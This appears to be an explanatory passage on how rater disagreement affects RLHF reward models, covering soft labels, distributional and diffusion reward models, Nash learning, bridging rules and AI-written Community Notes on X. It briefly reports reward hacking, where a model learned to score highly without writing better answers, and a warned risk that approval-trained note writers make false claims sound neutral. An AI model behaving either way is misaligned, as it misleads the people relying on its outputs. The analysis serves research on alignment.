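Treating disagreement as noise has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. The Borda theorem helps explain why. Suppose everyone accidentally chooses the answer they don't want 20% of the time. The Borda scores of P, R and S change from 0.60, 0.70 and 0.20 to 0.56, 0.62 and 0.32, which are closer together but in the same order. Such accidents make a reward model less confident but don't change which answer it scores higher, as long as there are enough labels.

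There is evidence that people are about this unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which of two chatbot replies they would rather receive, and had ten of them repeat some of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each choice has a 20% chance of being wrong, two choices by the same person will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The sample is small, and some people may have moved to or from the "about the same" option instead of switching to the other reply. Because of this inconsistency, the paper tested its models only on pairs where somebody had called one reply "much better".

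Disagreement about summaries also looks largely like error. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. After the researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. A rise that large suggests many of the original disagreements happened because one person had missed something, though some people may have given in to more confident colleagues. A short discussion probably wouldn't raise agreement about abortion that much.

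*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many recorded preferences aren't settled opinions. In one of its examples, two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls got harm ratings of 100 and 0. Nobody could plausibly hold both views, and the paper recommends leaving ratings with no plausible basis out of training. For other inconsistencies, such as judging a reply by its honesty on one occasion and its tact on another, it suggests that developers ask more carefully instead of deleting the answers. It distinguishes these inconsistencies from real conflicts of values, such as whether a chatbot should agree with a user's political statement.

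The noise interpretation is right about some disagreements but not all of them. Random error can't explain why conservatives and liberals gave systematically different ratings to the same replies. It also fits poorly with what Zhang and colleagues found in the disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Over 75% of those disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, and a person's preference for short answers is probably stable from one week to the next.

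Asking people the same question twice can separate errors from lasting disagreement, even when both are present. If everyone had the same preference but chose against it 20% of the time, two people would agree 68% of the time, as often as one person would repeat their own earlier choice. If people with the same error rate were split 60/40 between opposite preferences, each person would still repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time, but two people would agree only about 51% of the time. The gap between those two rates comes from lasting disagreement.

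Averages can hide both kinds of disagreement, but they don't always. Jha got the same ranking from experts and crowd workers, but that depended on having only six models to rank. Jha estimates a 0.86 probability that the same amount of disagreement would change the order with ten models.

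## Ways to keep disagreement and time in the training data

No training method can recover information that nobody recorded. Recording five fields would have distinguished most of the cases that look the same under a net score or a single label.

| Field | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Upvotes and downvotes, kept apart | Q, with 20 votes and no critics, from P and R, with 60 for and 40 against |
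| Number of viewers | E, with 50 net votes from 1,250 viewers, from L, with 25 from 250 |
| A code for each rater | P, which divided the camps, from R, which didn't |
| Time of each vote or label | A Python 2 answer that earned its votes years ago from one that still works |
| Score on the screen at that time | Votes cast under a high score from votes cast under a low one, which helps to estimate herding |

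Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. Their examples include the rater's identity and the date.

Most of these fields take little work to record. A site with a net score usually has both counts already, and the software that records a vote can also record the time and the score on display. Views are harder because they keep changing. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X's own AI note writer handles this. Each time a post appears in a feed of candidates for a note, the software saves its views, replies, reposts and age. A model trained later therefore gets the numbers from that moment, not the latest totals. The software also divides engagement by views and by age, as a fair comparison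 of E and L would require.

A rater code is useful even when each person labels very little. Halpern and colleagues survey proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person, but not one, can reveal how common each type of preference is. This requires the dataset to show which comparisons came from the same person.

Recording the date of each label helps with what the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls annotator drift, a change in labels over time. The textbook recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. A developer could, for instance, give raters the same 50 pairs every few months. The textbook lists drift as a source of error, but drift can also mean that raters have changed their minds, and the dates let later users of the data decide how to treat it.

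The rater code carries the greatest privacy risk. A long list of one person's votes on immigration, religion and abortion is a political profile, even under a pseudonym. If somebody mentions in public which note they rated and when, anyone with the file could find their code and look up their other ratings. A company could instead identify the camps itself and publish only each item's approval rate in each camp. That would be safer and would still distinguish P from R, but outsiders couldn't check how the company drew the camps. Rounding times to the day also helps, and would still show that an answer went out of date, but it would hide how raters react in the hour after a note appears.

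### Soft labels and margins

Soft labels require the smallest change to ordinary training, but many datasets have only one judgment per pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to estimate the missing disagreement with a language model. They had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness, and turned the votes into a margin:

margin = |votes for the first answer − 5| ÷ 5

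A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, a 6–4 vote gives 0.2 and a tie gives 0. The training loss subtracted this margin from the gap between the reward model's two scores, so the model had to separate undisputed pairs more widely than disputed ones.

To test this, three people looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On the 106 pairs where the prompt had several correct answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. It stayed at about 0.80 on pairs where the prompt had one correct answer.

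The improvement is modest, and the method doesn't fix the problem with majority labels. A disputed pair with a margin of 0 gets the ordinary loss on its one human label, so nothing stops the gap from growing past 0.405. Correlation is also a lenient measure. In an example from *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), the true shares on two items are 40% and 50%, and a model predicts 10% and 20%. The correlation is perfect, although the model badly underestimates the disagreement. In Padmakumar and colleagues' test, the average error on prompts with several correct answers fell only from 26 to 23 percentage points. They also acknowledge that evidence is mixed on whether a language model can stand in for a varied group of people.

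Newer work uses datasets that already have several judgments per pair. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four of these datasets, once with soft labels and once with majority labels. On one of the four, MultiPref, majority labels led to a higher score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models (75.9% against 71.7%), but soft labels led to better predictions of human choices on the PPE-P benchmark (59.3% against 57.1%).

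The bigger difference was in confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25. On PPE-P, the soft-label model scored 0.236 and the majority-label model 0.295. The majority-label model picked the winner more often than not, but was so overconfident that always predicting 50% would have scored better.

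Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to train a small language model. With majority labels, results soon got worse because the language model learned to score highly without writing better answers. They don't report the same decline for soft labels. But a stronger reward model judged the answers, so this isn't direct evidence of what people would prefer.

Other recent work treats conflicting labels as a problem of data quality. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) weight each training example by how much it improves results on a small, trusted target set. They trained on about 155,000 choices by LMArena visitors, with a target set of science, mathematics and coding questions labeled by qualified people or automatic checks. The weights reduced the loss on new questions of this kind by 15%. This is a good approach for questions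 with right answers, such as whether a proof is valid. On contested content, whoever picks the target set decides which side the method favors. If the target labels came from camp A, the method would learn to give camp B's labels little weight.

### Reward models that predict a spread of scores

A soft label can shrink the gap between two answers, but each answer still gets one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, from 2023, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead. In one version, the reward model predicts an average and a standard deviation, and the chance that answer a beats answer b is:

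Φ( (average of a − average of b) ÷ √(spread of a² + spread of b²) )

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

They tested both versions on Anthropic's HH data, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which standard applied. In the version with averages and spreads, the text of the answers could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two were combined. The drop showed that something outside the text was affecting the labels.

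They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. For the version with fixed scores, the rate rose to 32.1% when they used its average. When they instead scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 66.2%.

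Scoring answers by the bottom of the range penalises every kind of disagreement. This is useful when people disagree because an answer is dangerous, but it also penalises a political answer that one camp loves and the other dislikes, whether the critics are right or wrong.

Fang and colleagues identified a deeper problem, which is that pairwise labels can't determine the spread. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Their fix adds two rough labels for each answer, saying whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the low bar is at 0 and the high bar at 1, then:

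spread = 1 ÷ (z for the low bar − z for the high bar)

Here z is the position on the bell curve that matches the share of judgments above each bar. Suppose 84% of judgments put an answer above the low bar and 16% put it above the high one. The z values are about 1 and −1, so the spread is 0.5. For a second answer with shares of 60% and 40%, the spread is about 2. Both answers average 0.5, so only the spread shows that people disagree much more about the second.

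When the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash provided the rough labels, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4% for models trained on MultiPref. On PPE-P's human choices, accuracy was 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% from soft labels alone. Part of the RewardBench gain may therefore come from adding a strong language model's labels rather than from a better account of human disagreement.

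A bell curve also has only one peak. Nearly everyone in camp A would give P a high score and nearly everyone in camp B a low one, so the peak would fall in the middle, where almost nobody is. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a technique borrowed from image generators. The model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a score for an answer. Repeating this 32 times for the same answer gives 32 scores, which can gather around more than one value.

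They compared the model's predictions with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. People's helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of answers. The model predicted separate clusters of scores for 55.5% of these answers, but also for 37.6% of the answers on which people roughly agreed. These figures imply that an answer with predicted clusters had about a 53% chance of being disputed, compared with 43% for any answer, so predicted clusters are only weak evidence of disagreement. The human clusters are uncertain too, because each answer had only a few raters and one unusual rater can look like a separate group.

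Wang and colleagues found the spread more useful when the model could skip uncertain comparisons. Dropping the least certain 30% of helpfulness comparisons raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. A developer could send the dropped pairs to more human raters. When the model had to choose the best of up to 32 answers every time, penalising a wide spread improved accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

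### Several reward models and an explicit rule

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group, such as a country, political party or subreddit, and then combine the models using a visible rule. But these groups may be a poor way to divide people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* argues that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, that preferences change with context, and that very small groups don't provide enough data.

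Its alternative needs no groups or rater codes. It trains a small set of reward models and weights them so that, for every pair, the weighted share of models that score an answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. For P against R, a model with a weight of 0.6 could score P higher and one with a weight of 0.4 could score R higher. Training adds one model at a time to reduce the remaining errors, then adjusts all the weights.

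On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched people's vote shares better than a single model that always chose the majority's answer. The improvement levelled off at about six models. This comparison slightly favours the sets because it counts only which answer a single model ranks first. A single model trained on soft labels could also predict 60% for P, though further training would still push the language model towards P.

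The method needs many labels per pair. Even a perfect set of models appears to have an average squared error of p(1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the true share and n is the number of raters. For a 60 to 40 split, that is 0.06 with four raters and 0.024 with ten. Datasets with many judgments per prompt, such as part of Community Alignment, are therefore valuable even though they cover fewer prompts than a dataset with one label per prompt.

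A set of models can match the shares without reproducing the real camps. One model could side with camp A on taxes and camp B on immigration, a combination no actual rater holds, and the set could still match the shares on every pair. The paper's method allows this because its goal is only to match the shares. The paper also shows how to remove models that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much accuracy. This protects users from extreme views, but it would also remove models representing a small minority that was right.

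Someone still has to decide what a user sees. The paper suggests showing several answers, combining them into one statement, choosing the model that fits the user's stated preference, or picking a model at random according to its weight. Each option has a drawback. Several answers take longer to read, a random choice might give opposite advice to someone who asks twice, and matching answers to users can reinforce what they already believe. The paper says a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer for highly contested questions, although neutral wording can also be biased.

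*Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method can account for diverse preferences and still discard acceptable alternatives if it ultimately selects one target. Selecting one may be unnecessary for a story or a recipe.

### Training directly on comparisons

Another approach, which Halpern and colleagues describe as Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. A preference model predicts how many people would prefer each of two answers. The language model then trains against versions of itself, and answers that win these comparisons become more likely. The goal is a mix of answers that no other mix can beat on average, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

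The difference from ordinary reward models appears when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer P to R, 60% prefer R to S and 70% prefer S to P. The Borda scores are 0.45 for P, 0.50 for R and 0.55 for S, so a reward model ranks S first, and strong further training would make the language model write S nearly every time. The maximal lottery is 25% P, 50% R and 25% S. Against this mix, each answer wins half of its comparisons.

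If one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always chooses it. In the earlier example where S was a poorer draft of R, the lottery gives P all the probability. This is an improvement in that adding S no longer changes the winner from P to R, but camp B never gets its favourite. Training directly on comparisons removes some arbitrary effects of scoring but doesn't protect minorities.

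The main argument for Nash learning in Halpern and colleagues' survey is a theorem about how much satisfaction a method can lose in the worst case. Suppose each person values every answer between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably they choose the answer they value more. The theorem concerns the ratio of the best possible average value to the average value the method achieves. When η is large, the worst-case ratio is at least about η for an ordinary reward model with no limit on further training. For Nash learning it is at most about η ÷ 2, and no rule can guarantee a lower ratio from one comparison per person.

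That is a real improvement, but the guarantee describes the worst case, not typical results. Comparisons still don't show how much people care, so with only two possible answers, the students who need information about the Pell Grant would lose here too.

### Rewarding agreement across camps

Bridging can serve as a training signal if the system predicts how different people will react and rewards answers that work for all of them. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind tried this with small groups in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They asked people in the UK to write their opinions on questions such as whether to tax the rich more. A 70-billion-parameter language model used each group's opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might accept.

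A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, given what that person had written. The system combined these predictions only afterward, using a rule the researchers could change. They could take the average, the lowest prediction, or something in between. The system chose the draft with the highest combined score.

People preferred the trained model's statements to those of a language model without this training more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a person more than 65% of the time. The researchers sometimes left out one or two opinions without telling the group. The people whose opinions were left out were more likely to reject the statement, which suggests that the statements reflected the particular opinions and weren't pleasant generalities. The study involved 3,211 people and cost about £46,000, so asking for individual opinions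 is affordable at this scale.

A compromise statement can mention a minority's concerns and still reject their proposal. In one published example, two people thought speed limits were mostly fine, and a third wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. The statement says that current limits are appropriate, then calls for stricter enforcement and more education about fuel and pollution.

The choice of rule can matter a lot in principle. Suppose everyone in camp A approves of a new answer, T, and so do 22 of the 40 people in camp B.

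| Rule | P | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over people | 60% | 60% | 82% |
| Average of the two camps | 51% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Lower camp's approval | 7.5% | 60% | 55% |

Averaging approval over people can't distinguish P from R. Scoring each answer by its approval in the camp that likes it less separates them sharply, but it also ranks R above T, although T has far more support overall and a majority in both camps. A developer might instead require a minimum approval rate in each camp, then choose the answer with the highest average among those that meet it. With a minimum of 50%, P would be excluded and T would win.

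Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between their rules in either the average or the lowest rating. The drafts were all attempts at a compromise, so the rules may often have picked similar drafts.

Every version of the lower-camp rule depends on how raters are divided into camps. Suppose, as in the Community Notes example with a missing second line, that the 60 people who approved of R trust public institutions and the other 40 don't. Suppose also that 60% of each political camp trusts institutions, and that trust is unrelated to votes on P. If the raters are divided by trust instead of politics, P gets 60% approval in both groups, while R gets 100% in one and 0% in the other. The rule now prefers P, though the votes are the same. A developer should check whether a result holds under other reasonable ways of dividing the raters.

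### AI note writers on X

X has the largest public record of ratings across camps, and its Community Notes team has proposed training AI on it. Li, De and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from community feedback in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft note. The note intercept calculated from those predictions would be the reward for the language model that writes the notes. People would still rate the real notes and decide which ones appear.

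The intercept is a better training target than a raw average, but if it is the only target, strong support in one camp can still make up for weak support in the other.

Li and colleagues also warn that a language model might settle into a bland style that offends nobody, and suggest rewarding unusual approaches as well as high scores. They are more worried about notes that persuade people without being accurate. A model trained to win approval could get better at making false claims sound neutral and backing them with impressive sources.

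AI writers have been proposing notes on X since September 2025. R Street Institute examined the first seven months, in which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. Overall, 18.0% of AI-written notes were published, compared with 8.9% of human-written ones. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI-written ones and 68.5% of the human-written ones helpful. These rates imply that about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes reached a verdict. The difference in how often notes reached a verdict therefore contributed more to the twofold publication gap than the difference in how often those verdicts were favorable.

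AI notes also needed fewer ratings per published note (304) than human notes did (908). But AI and human writers wrote about different posts. An AI writer can choose posts that already have many requests for a note, which makes a verdict more likely. Raters most often complained that AI notes were unnecessary, but they praised the notes' sources and neutral tone.

By June 2026, X's own system, the Community Writer, was proposing 41% of all notes and producing 52% of the published ones, according to Miller and colleagues. One of its language models is a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data. Other models predict which posts are likely to get a published note, reject weak drafts, and delete notes that are doing badly with raters. Deleting those notes saves raters' time, but it could also inflate an AI writer's success rate if the deleted notes aren't counted.

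X sets each AI writer's daily limit using this formula:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all notes that count

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict don't count. A note with hundreds of ratings does count if the camps disagree about it, and it lowers the hit rate even if it is accurate. Developers therefore have a reason to write notes about scams rather than Gaza, since X publishes a much larger share of notes about scams. This uses raters' time efficiently, but the most contested posts could end up with the fewest notes.

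Writing notes faster doesn't necessarily get them published faster, because ratings from people still take time to arrive. R Street found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict and human notes took 6.3, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Timing is more complicated when AI revises a note after people have rated it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's Collaborative Notes, in which an experienced contributor requests a note, AI drafts it, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. The AI can then replace the draft with a revised version. A training record needs to keep each version with its own ratings. Otherwise, a complaint about a mistake in the first draft could count against the corrected one.

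Approval from both camps doesn't prove that a note is true. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the Community Notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, so approval and accuracy have gone together on at least one divisive subject. But the study covered notes from before X let AI write them, and the link could weaken once developers train models to win approval.

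Bridging can also block a minority view that is right. Suppose M accurately corrects something camp A believes, and 5% of camp A and 92.5% of camp B approve of it. M gets 40% if we average over people, 49% if we average the two camps and 5% if we take the lower camp's approval. R and P both beat it under all three rules. We can't tell from the ratings that M is accurate, so somebody has to check its sources.
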